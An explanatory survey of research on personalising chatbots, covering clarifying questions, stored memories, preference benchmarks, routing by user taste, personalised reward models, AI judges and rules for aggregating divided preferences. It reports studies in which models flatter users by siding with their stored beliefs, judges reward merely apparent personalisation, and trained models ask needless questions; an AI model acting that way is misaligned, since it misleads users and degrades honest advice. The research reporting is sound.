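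The team trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model this way and compared it with the same model prompted to ask questions. The trained model succeeded more often, at 16.5% versus 12.5% on mathematics problems and 13.0% versus 11.0% on coding tasks. These are large relative gains, but both models failed most of the time.

A study with 201 people gives better evidence that the questions are useful. Each person wrote a document over at least eight turns with one of three assistants: an untuned model, a model only prompted to ask questions, or the trained model. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model than with the untuned one, and people spent 10.4% less time. They spent 15.6% less time than with the prompted model, which some found repetitive. Questions can therefore save more time than they take, though the trained model sometimes asked for information people had already given.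 Requiring eight turns may have favoured a model trained for long conversations.

Training the model to ask questions also made it ask more needless ones. On a separate test, it asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16% before training, and on 28% of clear ones, up from 10%. Suppose a needed question adds 3 points, as in the laptop example, and every question subtracts 1 point. The extra questions then help overall only if more than about 20% of requests are ambiguous.

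Newer methods add a separate reward for choosing when to ask. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) rewards a question by how much the user's reply raises the probability that a fixed model gives to the correct answer, so a question that draws out useful information gets a higher reward than a vague one. A second reward depends on whether the request was really ambiguous. *When and What to Ask* (2026) turns ordinary test questions into conversations with a checklist of missing facts, and the simulated user reveals each fact only if the model asks for it. This extends RLVR to clarifying questions. Both methods start from questions with known answers, but requests for personal advice usually don't have them.

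### Whether current models ask

How often a chatbot asks depends strongly on the model and the task. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) found that in logs of real conversations with OpenAI's earlier models, the chatbot sought or offered clarification in 2% of its turns, and users in 6% of theirs. People playing the assistant in another dataset also clarified in 2% of turns, so the low rate is not in itself a fault. But the chatbots gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of turns, compared with 5% for the human assistants. Misunderstandings also tended to persist. Users signalled a problem in 12% of turns overall, but in 30% of turns that followed an earlier signal.

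A model may recognise that a question is ambiguous and still not ask for clarification. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1,000 factual questions. When told to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most models correctly identified 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When simply given the questions, none asked for clarification on more than about 5% of them. Many models also labelled clear questions as ambiguous, so the 60% to 80% figure overstates how well they could tell the two apart. Supplying relevant documents made the models ask even less, perhaps because the documents made every question look answerable.

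Newer models ask more often, at least when a lot is missing. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed details from research questions and gave the edited questions to AI agents that search the web and write reports. When they removed only the user's preferences, such as criteria for a comparison or the desired format, GPT-5.4 asked for clarification in 0% to 2% of runs, depending on the benchmark. When they also removed scope and technical terms, it asked in 13% to 18%. Two smaller agents built for research almost never asked.

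On one benchmark, GPT-5.4's average score for meeting the original request fell from 0.61 to 0.22 when all of these details were removed. The reports' citations stayed about as accurate, so a reader might not notice that a report answered a different question. Removing only the preferences lowered the score less, but these were academic questions, where preferences matter less than they do to a laptop buyer.

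An agent can also state an assumption and continue, which lets the user correct it without waiting. In three of four conditions, the agents that did this lost more quality than those that noticed nothing missing. Wen and colleagues suggest that the agents may have noticed only the more serious gaps, so this result does not show that stating assumptions is harmful.

Models from different companies also differ greatly in how often they ask questions. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models simulated office tasks with information missing, along with a tool for asking the user. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. But in similar tests, *LHAW* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 asked unnecessary questions in 38% of the trials in which it asked anything, while Gemini models most often asked too little. These differences suggest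 that developers' training choices affect how often models ask, and that a reluctance to ask is not inherent in language models.

### When users don't know the answer

Asking works only if the user knows what they need. A laptop buyer may be able to name the programs they use but not say how much memory they want. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, divide product features into three kinds: those people can state a preference about when asked, such as price, those they can judge only after seeing examples, and those they can judge only after an explanation.

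In a study of 25 people shopping for a sweater, every participant needed examples or an explanation for at least one of ten features. People could state a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation. Different people needed help with different features, so a fixed list of questions would not suit everybody.

Saracay and colleagues then tested five models with simulated shoppers who learned about their own preferences in this way. After up to five turns, the model recommended five items and the shopper picked one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when given a full list of preferences at the start, but 27.6% of the time when it had to work with the shopper. No model working with the shopper exceeded 56% on clothes, films or books. The models could search well but did too little to help shoppers work out what they wanted.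 The exact figures depend on how the simulation models learning, although the sweater study supports the simulation's main assumptions.

### Instructions, presets and memories

A chatbot that keeps a user's answers does not have to ask again. Custom instructions are text that a user writes once and the service adds to the model's input in later conversations. A style preset works similarly, but the developer writes the instruction and the user picks it from a menu, for example to get shorter or more formal answers. With stored memory, the system saves notes from conversations or retrieves parts of old ones, and adds them to the input when they seem relevant.

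Asking users what they need and remembering their answers doesn't require changing the model's parameters, so one model can serve everyone. But *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) points out that a long history has to be summarised to fit into the input, which loses detail, and that a prompt can change a model's style more easily than its underlying reasoning.

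*A Durable Synthesis of You* (Gaertner, 2026) uses companies' announcements to trace how they have steadily stored more about their users. OpenAI introduced memory in ChatGPT in February 2024 as a way to avoid repeating information, and in April 2025 it extended the feature to draw on more of a user's past chats. Google, Microsoft and Meta announced similar features between late 2024 and April 2025. In March 2026, Google launched a tool for importing memories from other companies' assistants into Gemini, so an incorrect note about a user can now move from one service to another.

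These features differ most in who decides what is recorded. Users choose their own instructions and presets, but often don't choose their stored memories. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, analysed 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users. ChatGPT had created 96% of them without an explicit request, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT May Be Building Psychological Profiles of Everyday Users Behind the Scenes* (2026). About 52% described something psychological, such as a desire, belief or emotion, and 28% contained personal data as European law defines it.

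Most entries had some basis in what users wrote, since 84% shared wording with their conversations, but such entries can still be wrong. When one user asked for bands similar to Nirvana, ChatGPT recorded that the user liked Nirvana. That is a reasonable guess, but the user might have been looking for music for somebody else. Similarly, if a parent asks about light laptops for a student, ChatGPT could record that the parent prefers light laptops. The people in the study volunteered their data, so the percentages may not hold for all users.

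Dash and colleagues propose a tool that warns users when a message is likely to produce a sensitive memory and suggests a different wording. The tool protects privacy, but it doesn't check whether the memories already stored are true.

### Whether models follow what users told them

A requirement is easiest to meet when the user states it in the current request. In *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?*, Hallak, Ziser and Chechik (2026) checked 3,129 answers from seven models to people who wanted a car with a particular transmission or drivetrain, such as four-wheel drive. They confirmed 34 violations, half of them by one small model and none by GPT-5 or Claude Opus. The true number may be higher, because vehicle records could show whether the car met the requirement for only 390 of the answers.

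Hallak and colleagues also distinguish between failing to follow a user's requirement and inventing a new one. If a car buyer mentions harsh winters, a chatbot has reason to ask about driving in snow, but not to rule out every car without four-wheel drive. Stored memories give a chatbot more details from which it could infer requirements without good evidence.

Following a preference from an earlier conversation is harder. Several benchmarks test this:

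- **PrefEval** contains 1,000 pairs of a preference and a related question, on 20 everyday topics. As *Learning What to Share and What to Personalize* (2026) describes, it places unrelated conversation between the two. The model then either writes an answer or picks the one of four options that fits the preference. Picking is easier to grade, but writing is closer to ordinary use, where nobody lists the options.
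- **PersonaMem** tests whether a model remembers a preference over many sessions and replaces it when the user's mind changes. *Disentangling Long-Term Memory via Latent Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) also uses a harder part of its successor, PersonaMem-v2, where users never state the preference and the model has to infer it from scattered clues.
- **PairPref** gives the model a correct memory and tests whether it should affect the answer. *PairPref* (2026) treats ignoring an irrelevant preference as a skill of its own. A buyer's taste for light laptops, for instance, should not influence advice about a server.

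Real users' preferences often change without the users saying so. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) draws on about a million records of people's online activity and follows 1,554 cases of sustained interest in a type of content. The interest faded in 13% of cases, so an older memory of it should have counted for less. A sudden burst of interest is harder to interpret, because it may be the start of a lasting preference or the result of a single event.

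*Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) tests a simpler kind of preference change. An assistant follows a simulated user's old preference, this causes a problem, and the user states a new rule. For example, a user who first wanted a single solution might later ask for several. Every memory system receives each of the 20 changes at the same point and in the same words, which makes it easier to attribute differences in later behaviour to the memory system. But because the user states the new rule outright, success would not show that a system can notice a preference that slowly fades.

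### Using a memory or asking again

In the laptop example, a stored note that the chatbot follows without checking is worse than no note if it is right less than 70% of the time. The right machine is worth 10 and the wrong one nothing, so following a note that names the machine the buyer now needs with probability p is worth 10p on average, compared with 7 for the compromise.

A good note also makes a question less valuable. If the note is right 90% of the time, following it is worth 9 points, so a question with a reliable answer adds only 1 point instead of 3. It may still be worth asking if the question is easy to answer, such as "Is this for programming again?" As the note gets older, or the request looks less like the ones it came from, p falls and asking adds more. A system therefore needs to store when and how it learned each preference, along with the preference itself.

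## What personalised answers gain and what they cost

In the earlier laptop example, giving each buyer the right machine raised the average value from 7 to 10, but those numbers were made up. The real gain depends on how much users' preferences differ and how much a system can find out about them. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) estimates this gain from votes on Arena, the public comparison site formerly called Chatbot Arena.

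### A model of what Arena users prefer

An Arena user types a prompt and sees answers from two randomly assigned, unnamed models. The user can vote for one answer, declare a tie or reject both. Fradkin and colleagues took 128,317 English-language comparisons from 2024 and 2025, covering 105 models. They fitted their choice model to 115,396 of these and tested it on the rest. They measured thirteen features of each answer, such as length, tables, emoji, links and hedging, and had a language model score each answer's accuracy from 0 to 10.

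Leaving out a small effect of which side an answer appears on, the value of model m's answer to user i's prompt p is

V = Σ w_k(i, p) · x_k(p, m) + δ(m) − a(i, p) · L(s)

Each x_k is a feature of the answer or a fact about the model, such as its benchmark score, and w_k is the weight this user gives it for this prompt. δ(m) is the model's remaining appeal to the average user. L(s) is the value an answer loses by having accuracy score s instead of a perfect 10, and a is how much this user cares about accuracy. If V₀ is the value of rejecting both answers, the user picks answer A with probability

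exp(V_A) / (exp(V_A) + exp(V_B) + exp(V₀))

Economists call this a random-coefficients model because it treats each user's weights as random draws from a population. Fradkin and colleagues assume most weights follow bell curves, and estimate the average and spread of each. They treat every vote as coming from a different person, so they learn how much tastes vary but not what any particular voter likes. Letting voters reject both answers helps reveal this variation, much as a third laptop helped reveal polarised buyers in the earlier example.

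The estimates show that an average can hide much disagreement. The weight on a table averages 0.16, so a user with average tastes picks an answer with a table over an otherwise identical one 54% of the time. But the standard deviation of that weight is 0.78, so about 42% of users prefer the answer without the table. Users are also split over emoji, which 46% dislike, and differ most over links. They agree more about length, with only 9% preferring shorter answers.

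Accuracy matters more than any of these, but mainly when an answer is bad. The average user picks an answer scored 7 for accuracy over one scored 3 in 73% of comparisons, but picks a perfect answer over one scored 7 in only 57%. In the model, 16% of users give accuracy no weight, but that figure depends on the assumption that nobody prefers less accurate answers, and errors by the AI judge may also have affected it.

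### Choosing among ten models

Fradkin and colleagues then used the estimated preferences to test routers, systems that decide which model's answer a user receives. They collected answers from ten models to 4,916 prompts and simulated 1,000 users with tastes drawn from the estimated population. The baseline gave every user the answer from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model with the highest average value.

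The table shows each router's average gain over the baseline and how often users would prefer its choice. The gains are on the Bradley–Terry scale, so a one-point lead means a 73% chance of being preferred.

| What the router knows | What it chooses among | Mean gain | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Answers from ten models | 0.25 | 54% |
| Prompt | Ten answers from Gemini | 0.32 | 56% |
| User | Ten models, before seeing any answers | 0.24 | 55% |
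| Prompt and user | Ten answers from Gemini | 0.55 | 61% |
| Prompt and user | Answers from ten models | 0.81 | 65% |

The router that knows both the prompt and the user has a 65% win rate, which includes many cases in which it changes nothing. It chooses the baseline answer 29% of the time, and each of these ties counts as half a win. In the other 71% of cases, users prefer its choice to the baseline answer 71% of the time. The overall win rate is therefore 0.29 × 50% + 0.71 × 71%, or about 65%.

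A router that knows the prompt and sees all ten answers gains 0.25, and one that also knows the user gains 0.81. Fradkin and colleagues therefore attribute 69% of the 0.81 to knowing the user. The user's share is smaller if it is counted first, because a router that knows only the user gains 0.24. That router must choose one model for all of a user's prompts without seeing any answers, so its 55% win rate is not directly comparable with the 54% for knowing the prompt.

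Choosing the best of ten Gemini answers for a known user achieves about two-thirds of the full gain, because the same model gives a different answer each time. Using ten different models adds the rest. When the router is given only the prompt, ten models do slightly worse than ten Gemini answers, so a variety of models helps only when the router is also given the user's identity.

The models chosen by the best router average 63 on a benchmark index, compared with 70 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Users in the simulation are willing to give up some general ability for answers that suit them.

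### Learning a user's tastes and stating them

A real service would first have to learn each user's tastes. In a simulation with 200 users, the router started from the population's average tastes and updated its estimate after each vote. After ten comparisons, it had closed 29% of the gap between routing by prompt alone and routing by both prompt and user. After forty, it had closed 58% of the gap, and its win rate had risen to 60%.

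This is faster than one might expect from the earlier calculations about sparse data, partly because the router only has to identify the best of ten answers, not estimate every weight precisely. It also starts with the true distribution of tastes, which a real service would have to estimate.

Generating ten answers for every request takes a lot of compute. When the router had to choose a model before seeing any answers, it won 50% of the time using the prompt alone, no better than the baseline, and 54% when it also used tastes learned from 40 choices. Individual answers are hard to predict because repeated answers from one model to the same prompt vary in value about as much as the prompt-specific differences between models.

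A cheaper alternative is to tell one model what the user likes. Fradkin and colleagues turned each of 100 simulated users' strongest tastes into at most four plain instructions, such as "be concise" or "use tables". On the same 100 prompts, Gemini with these instructions beat the baseline 68% of the time, compared with 65% for the best router. The same answers won only 49% of the time when judged by the average user's tastes, so the instructions helped the intended user without improving answers in general. Letting the router choose among ordinary and instructed answers from six models raised the win rate to 77%.

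Links accounted for 42% of the gain from instructions over a fresh answer written without instructions. Fradkin and colleagues caution that their model counts a broken link the same as a working one, and that Gemini may have added some broken links. If links had no value, instructions would win 61% of the time and the router 64%.

### What the predicted win rates leave out

No one voted on the routed or instructed answers. They were chosen and graded using the same estimated preferences, so any error in those estimates would make some choices look better than they are. This is over-optimisation again, and broken links are one way it could arise.

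Fradkin and colleagues also assume that each user's tastes are stable. Because they treat votes as independent, they can't separate lasting differences between people from changes in one person's needs. If changing needs explain much of the estimated variation, a record of past votes would help less than it does in the simulation.

Arena's voters choose to use the site and to vote, so their tastes may differ from other people's. The ten models date from 2025 or earlier, and Fradkin and colleagues expect their method to stay useful longer than the exact figures. Besides accuracy, the study mostly measures the style of answers. It doesn't measure whether a recommendation suits the user's purpose, so it can't show how much Raschka's laptop buyers would gain from the right advice.

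### How much the choice of method matters

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of predicting people's preferences, from one pooled reward model to a separate model for each person. Accuracy differed by up to 36% between methods, but only where users strongly disagreed.

The methods differed most on P-SOUPS, a synthetic dataset built around opposing tastes, in which at least one user disagrees with the others on every pair. On the TL;DR summaries, most methods performed about equally. The majority's choice already matched each of the five annotators 81% to 87% of the time, so personalisation had little left to improve.

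A separate reward model for each person worked well because each person had supplied thousands of choices. The P-RLHF method, which shares information between people, improved on these separate models by up to 6%. For new simulated users, GPO, which trains an added network to learn from a few examples, came close to fully trained individual models with only 30 to 300 comparisons. Average accuracy can hide poor results for a minority. One of the eight simulated users in the third dataset, PersonalLLM, agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. The pooled model failed for this user, a separate model succeeded and the P-RLHF method partly succeeded.

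*PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2025) supplied simulated users for several of the methods described earlier. It collected eight good answers to each of 10,402 prompts and scored them with ten existing reward models. Each simulated user's preference is a different weighted average of the ten scores. Many personalised reward models represent each user's preference as a similar weighted sum, so results on this dataset may overstate how well those models would work for real people.

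Simulated users can also be too similar. A common shortcut is persona prompting, in which researchers ask a model what a person of a given age or profession would prefer. Most of 1,000 such personas chose the same answer for nearly 90% of prompts, while most of PersonalLLM's users agreed on only about half. A method that performs well with personas has therefore been tested on little of the disagreement it needs to handle.

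Zollo and colleagues also showed an 8-billion-parameter Llama model up to five answers that the user had liked for similar prompts. This improved its answers, but so did showing it answers the user had disliked and labelling them as liked. All the examples came from stronger models, so some of the improvement came from copying better writing. Using examples from similar users helped only slightly, even with a database of 10,000 people.

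### Reward models that don't know the user

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, started from 2,830 questions, each from a different person and with a list of what that person wanted covered. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that met those criteria and one that avoided them. Human raters gave both kinds of answer high marks for factual accuracy. For meeting the criteria, the first kind averaged above 4.8 out of 5 and the second below 1.5.

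The table shows how often different models preferred the answer that met the criteria. Each range covers three subject areas.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.4–75.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.3–73.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 65.5–70.9% |
| VPL, trained for personalisation | 58.3–67.3% |
| PAL, trained for personalisation | 48.8–51.5% |

The main test gave the models no information about the user, so the best result, 75.94%, does not show that Gemini failed to use such information. The models could succeed only where personal criteria overlapped with general quality, and raters did judge the rejected answers somewhat lower in general quality too. VPL and PAL had a further disadvantage because they normally learn from several choices per person, and the dataset has only one question from each person.

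Adding a user's raw history made most reward models less accurate. Accuracy recovered, and often exceeded its original level, when a trained model first turned the history into a list of the user's likely criteria. Reward models therefore seem to benefit more from a statement of what the user wants now than from a history they have to interpret themselves.

A reward model's accuracy on this test only weakly predicts the quality of the answers it helps produce. Ma and colleagues used six reward models to choose the best of 16 answers and to train small policies. The rank correlation between test accuracy and answer quality was 0.26 for choosing and 0.37 for training, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlations were lower for two older tests, but correlations this small could easily arise by chance among six models.

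### Whether AI judges can assess a personalised answer

Many of the gains reported for personalised models depend on an AI judge. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) suggests that such judges rate personalised answers too highly. The study drew descriptions of real users from their past conversations and paired them with new prompts, which five models answered with and without the relevant facts about the user. Human raters found 54.6% of the personalised answers no better than the ordinary ones. On average, they rated personalised answers from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only slightly better than neutral, and personalisation made two open models' answers worse.

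All the AI judges rated the personalised answers more highly than people did. The best judge's ratings correlated with human ratings at about 0.37, which is low, but the human raters' scores correlated with each other at only 0.33. The human raters were also judging on behalf of strangers, using prompts those strangers had not written, so nobody knows what the users themselves would have thought of the answers.

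Some model judges reward the appearance of personalisation. Several open models gave higher scores to answers that mentioned a fact about the user, such as an interest in machine learning, while human raters showed almost no such preference. In a more extreme case, *APM* (2026) found that telling a Qwen model to act as if it knew the user well raised a judge's personalisation score by 369%, although the model had no information about any user.

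*Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) provides a stronger test because it involved real users. Four AI judges tried to predict which parts of personalised research reports these users would dislike. The judges received the same papers and other background as the users, but did no better than always predicting the more common outcome.

Judges do much better with a written list of criteria. When given each person's criteria, the judge used by Ma and colleagues agreed with human ratings 97.5% of the time on which answer was better. *iPrefBench* (2026) reports 95.7% agreement between an AI judge and people on whether a phone-operating agent had met specific requirements. In both tests, the judge checks whether an answer follows stated preferences, which is easier than guessing whether someone will like it.

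Other evidence is harder to interpret. *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026) found that an AI judge agreed with the majority of human raters in 90% of comparisons, but the raters were nine computer-science students judging on behalf of other people. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), people agreed with one another 94% of the time on ordinary prompts and 40% on personalised ones, though the sample was too small to be conclusive. *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (Dong, Hu and Collier, 2024) found that AI judges guessing from a description of a person often disagreed with that person's real choices. Agreement exceeded 80% when the judge reported high confidence, so leaving uncertain cases to people may partly solve the problem.

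### More agreement and flattery

A model that knows a user may tell them what they want to hear. To measure this in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks. The students sent an average of 90 messages each. The team then gave five models requests for personal advice, with and without information from these conversations, and an AI judge assessed how readily the advice sided with the person asking.

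A stored profile of the user increased agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference for GPT-5.1 or Llama 4 Scout. But Llama became 15% more agreeable when given an artificial conversation unrelated to the user, so part of the effect may come from long conversations in general. GPT-5.1's result suggests that having information about a user doesn't necessarily make a model more agreeable.

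*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models with stored memories and questions that called for an objective answer. The median model gave in to the user's stored beliefs or self-image in 97% of cases, while GPT-5.2 did so in 59%. These rates don't describe ordinary use, because the team searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and counted a case as a failure if any of three attempts went wrong. Failures became much less common when the team removed the memories.

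Accurate memories can also mislead a model, so deleting false ones would not solve the problem. In a test reported in *MemAdapter* (Ning, Meng and colleagues, 2026), adding only accurate and relevant memories reduced a model's accuracy from 96% to 77%. For example, a note that the user is a cardiologist is a good reason to use technical language, but not to endorse a treatment the user prefers when the patient's test results favour another.

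Their remedy has the model consider which kinds of task each memory should and should not influence. The model then decides what the memory may affect in the current answer and checks the finished answer against that decision. With one memory system, this reduced failures on PersistBench's difficult sycophancy cases from 80% to 53.5%, while failures to use helpful memories rose only from 1% to 2%. With another system, failures to use helpful memories rose from 3% to 9%.

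### Guesses from thin evidence

A chatbot that builds a profile of its user can record a one-off event as a lasting trait. Zhang and colleagues had people check user descriptions that a Llama model had extracted from conversations, then sorted 1,225 doubtful ones by cause. In 54% of these, the model had generalised too far, such as inferring from a single translation request that someone was learning French. In another 16%, it had treated the content of a task as fact about the user, for example by recording the work experience in a fictional cover letter as the user's own.

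Models also use these details too often. Human raters judged about 20% of a user's recorded traits relevant to a given prompt, while the AI models chose 40% to 60%. In an example from *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026), a model used a stored note about enjoying a house full of people when giving advice about a moody cat. The paper attributes this to models' tendency to reuse words and ideas already in their input.

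Zhang and colleagues tested remedies for both problems. They trained a small classifier to flag poorly supported traits, which the Llama model then had to revise or remove. In a trial with 250 traits, the share that people accepted rose from 58% to more than 90%. They also trained a 4-billion-parameter model to judge relevance. People considered 61% of the traits it selected relevant, up from 27% before training. Both tests used small sets of mostly Western, English-language data. They also concerned individual traits, so they don't show whether the remedies would prevent stereotyped guesses based on gender or ethnicity.

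### Weaker safety judgments

Training a reward model on one person's preferences can damage abilities that have little to do with taste. Dong and colleagues took a reward model that was already good at recognising safe and well-reasoned answers and trained it further on individual users' choices. On the two synthetic datasets, it became better at predicting those users' preferences, but its results on safety and reasoning tests fell by up to 20%. With TL;DR's real annotators, who disagreed less, those test results hardly changed.

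The test measured which answers a reward model scored higher, not what a chatbot told people. A policy trained on such a reward could learn to give less safe answers, but Dong and colleagues did not train such a policy or test a remedy. One possible remedy is to leave the general reward model unchanged and adjust only a small set of user weights, but its effect on safety would need to be measured.

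### Narrower information

A personalised explanation may also present events from a viewpoint the user already holds. Jain and colleagues asked their 38 participants to rate how closely explanations of political topics reflected their views. Claude Sonnet 4 had inferred those views at least somewhat accurately for 45% of participants, and GPT-4.1 Mini for 71%. When a model had inferred their views accurately, participants rated its explanations as closer to those views by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale.

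An explanation can reflect someone's views without leaving out important facts, and the study did not follow participants long enough to see whether their opinions changed. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) found that personalised models became more emotionally accommodating, but whether they became less independent in their reasoning depended on the role they were playing. Jain and colleagues suggest that models might be able to detect when they are mirroring a user and correct for it, though this remedy still needs testing.

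### Private details in the wrong place

A stored fact can do harm when a model uses it where the user did not expect it. Pulipaka and colleagues tested for sycophancy and also for whether memories from one part of a user's life intruded on answers about another. The median model failed the intrusion test in 53% of cases, which were deliberately difficult, and failure rates ranged from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a Qwen model. Memories of education and formative experiences were especially likely to affect answers about health. Models also sometimes applied a user's traits to other people. A chatbot might assume, for example, that a buyer's child needs the same laptop as the buyer.

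These failures occurred in conversations with the user, so they revealed nothing to anyone else. But a user who asked for a letter or report could disclose the added detail by sending it on without noticing it. The benchmark does not measure how often that happens, or the risk that a company might misuse or lose its stored profiles.

Filtering memories reduces the problem but also removes useful ones. Pulipaka and colleagues tried supplying only memories close in meaning to the question. The strictest filter they report cut intrusions from 50% to zero and sycophancy from 88% to 14%, but the models then failed to make full use of helpful memories in 97% of cases, up from 20%. When another language model selected the memories, intrusions fell from 50% to 31% and failures to use helpful memories rose only from 19% to 27%, but sycophancy hardly changed.

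Written instructions offered a better compromise. In the most successful version, models were told to separate directly relevant memories from irrelevant ones and never to treat a user's opinions as facts. Pulipaka and colleagues nevertheless think the most effective protection is to avoid storing inappropriate memories. Their tests began with memories already stored, so they did not measure how well this would work.

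## Serving many people with one model

A chatbot can recommend a light laptop to one buyer and a powerful one to another. Averaging their preferences matters only when the chatbot doesn't know which buyer it is advising.

Other choices have to apply to every user. A rule against explaining how to make a nerve agent protects people who never use the chatbot, and it would not protect them if each user could switch it off. A chatbot's default treatment of contested public questions is also a shared choice, because it reaches millions of people who never stated a preference. The developer has to settle conflicting views on these matters, even if only by imposing its own.

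One request can involve both private and shared choices. A patient can decide how technical a medical answer should be, but not whether it should be accurate. Exceptions for some users still require shared rules. A developer that gave doctors more detail about dangerous drugs would need a rule about who counts as a doctor.

### One rule for a divided public

Suppose people disagree about how a chatbot should answer questions about doses of an illegal drug. It could refuse, answer in full, or answer with safety advice. Sixty percent of the public value refusing at 10 and a full answer at 0, while the other 40% value refusing at 0 and a full answer at 10. Everyone values the answer with safety advice at 7.

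The numbers are the same as in the earlier laptop example, so ordinary preference tuning again favours refusal, the majority's first choice, although safety advice has the higher mean utility. Here, however, one rule must apply to everyone, so no method can achieve a higher mean utility than the 7 from safety advice. The method of combining preferences therefore matters more than it does for laptops.

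### Protecting the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, begin with what they call an impossibility result. They compare how well a policy trained on one pooled reward serves a group with how well a policy trained for that group alone would serve it. Under their assumptions, the difference is at least

C · ε · (1 − η) / β²

Here η is the group's share of the annotators, ε measures how much its preferences differ from those of other groups, and C is a constant that depends on the models. As before, β is the weight of the KL penalty. The guaranteed loss is larger for small groups with unusual preferences.

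"Impossibility" is a strong name for this result. If two groups have different best policies, no method can produce a single policy that is best for both. A different method can only change how the groups share the loss.

MaxMin-RLHF chooses the policy whose worst-served group does as well as possible:

1. Start with several reward models, and assign each annotator to the one that best predicts that person's choices.
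2. Refit each reward model on the choices of its own annotators. Repeat both steps until the groups stop changing.
3. Calculate the current policy's average reward for each group.
4. Train the policy for a step on the reward of the group with the lowest average, then calculate the averages again.

In the drug example, this method picks the answer with safety advice, because its lowest value to any group is 7 and the other rules' lowest value is 0. The method can greatly reduce mean utility for a small gain to a small group. Suppose 99% of people value one rule at 10 and another at 3, while the remaining 1% value the first at 2 and the second at 3. MaxMin chooses the second rule, which cuts mean utility from 9.92 to 3.

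The method also requires a developer to compare rewards between groups, which preference data don't support well. Only differences between scores affect predicted choices, so the developer must choose where each group's scale starts, and that choice can change which group appears worst off. The data must also show which choices came from the same person. Halpern and colleagues note that one comparison per annotator isn't enough to determine which of two answers a more egalitarian rule should prefer.

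Chakraborty and colleagues first tested MaxMin on GPT-2, which they trained to write film reviews. In the simulated data, 80% of annotators preferred positive reviews and 20% preferred short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin's were both positive and short. This was an easy case because the two groups' preferences were compatible.

They then trained the 7-billion-parameter Tulu 2 model for three pairs of groups with different preferences. They used GPT-4 to simulate the annotators and to judge the results on 50 prompts. The table shows how often the trained model beat the original for the group that they made a minority in some runs.

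| Training | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model, minority outnumbered 10 to 1 | 45.1% | 46.0% | 45.0% |
| One reward model, equal groups | 52.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 60.0% | 56.0% | 55.6% |

The majority group did about as well under MaxMin as under the pooled reward that favoured it, with win rates of 54.5% to 57.8%. But MaxMin's training data drew equally on both groups, so the fairest comparison is with the middle row. MaxMin's gain over that row is eight points for one pair and two or three for the others, and these gains are uncertain with only 50 prompts. Much of the minority's improvement came from balancing the data.

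### Avoiding answers that some people would hate

Distributional preference learning, the method that gives each answer a range of values, can protect people without sorting them into groups. In one version, Siththaranjan and colleagues train the reward model to return a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each answer. The predicted probability that a beats b is

Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²))

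where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Answers whose results depend on hidden context tend to get a larger σ.

Siththaranjan and colleagues then give each answer a cautious score, the 1st percentile of its distribution, which is about μ − 2.33σ. Suppose a safe answer has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, while a helpful but dangerous one has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The dangerous answer has the higher mean, but its cautious score is about −1.5, compared with 0.5 for the safe answer.

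This rule would choose safety advice in the drug example, since only that answer is worth something to everybody. The rule protects people from answers they would hate, but it can also withhold answers that others badly need. In the Pell Grant example, most customers would rather not read about the grant, so the bottom of that answer's range is negative and leaving the grant out gets a higher cautious score.

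In the jailbreak test described earlier, cautious scoring with this version reduced the share of harmful answers ranked above safe ones from 30.5% to 20.3%, but it also lowered accuracy on helpfulness by two points, to 66.4%. The test covered only reward models, so it doesn't show how a chatbot trained on cautious scores would behave.

### Letting answers compete in pairs

Nash learning from human feedback does without a single score for each answer. It works directly with the margin between two answers, which is the share of people who prefer a to b minus the share who prefer b to a. The developer looks for a policy π that, on average, does not lose to any other policy π′:

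Σ π(a) · margin(a, b) · π′(b) ≥ 0 for every π′

The sum runs over all pairs of answers. Such a policy always exists, because the game is symmetric and one player's gain is the other's loss. With a fixed set of answers and no KL penalty, voting theorists call the solution a maximal lottery. For a language model, the developer approximates it by training the policy to win comparisons against versions of itself.

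If one answer beats every rival by majority vote, the maximal lottery always chooses it, however strongly the minority prefers another. In the drug example, refusing beats each alternative by 60% to 40%, so the chatbot always refuses and 40% of people get the rule they value at 0.

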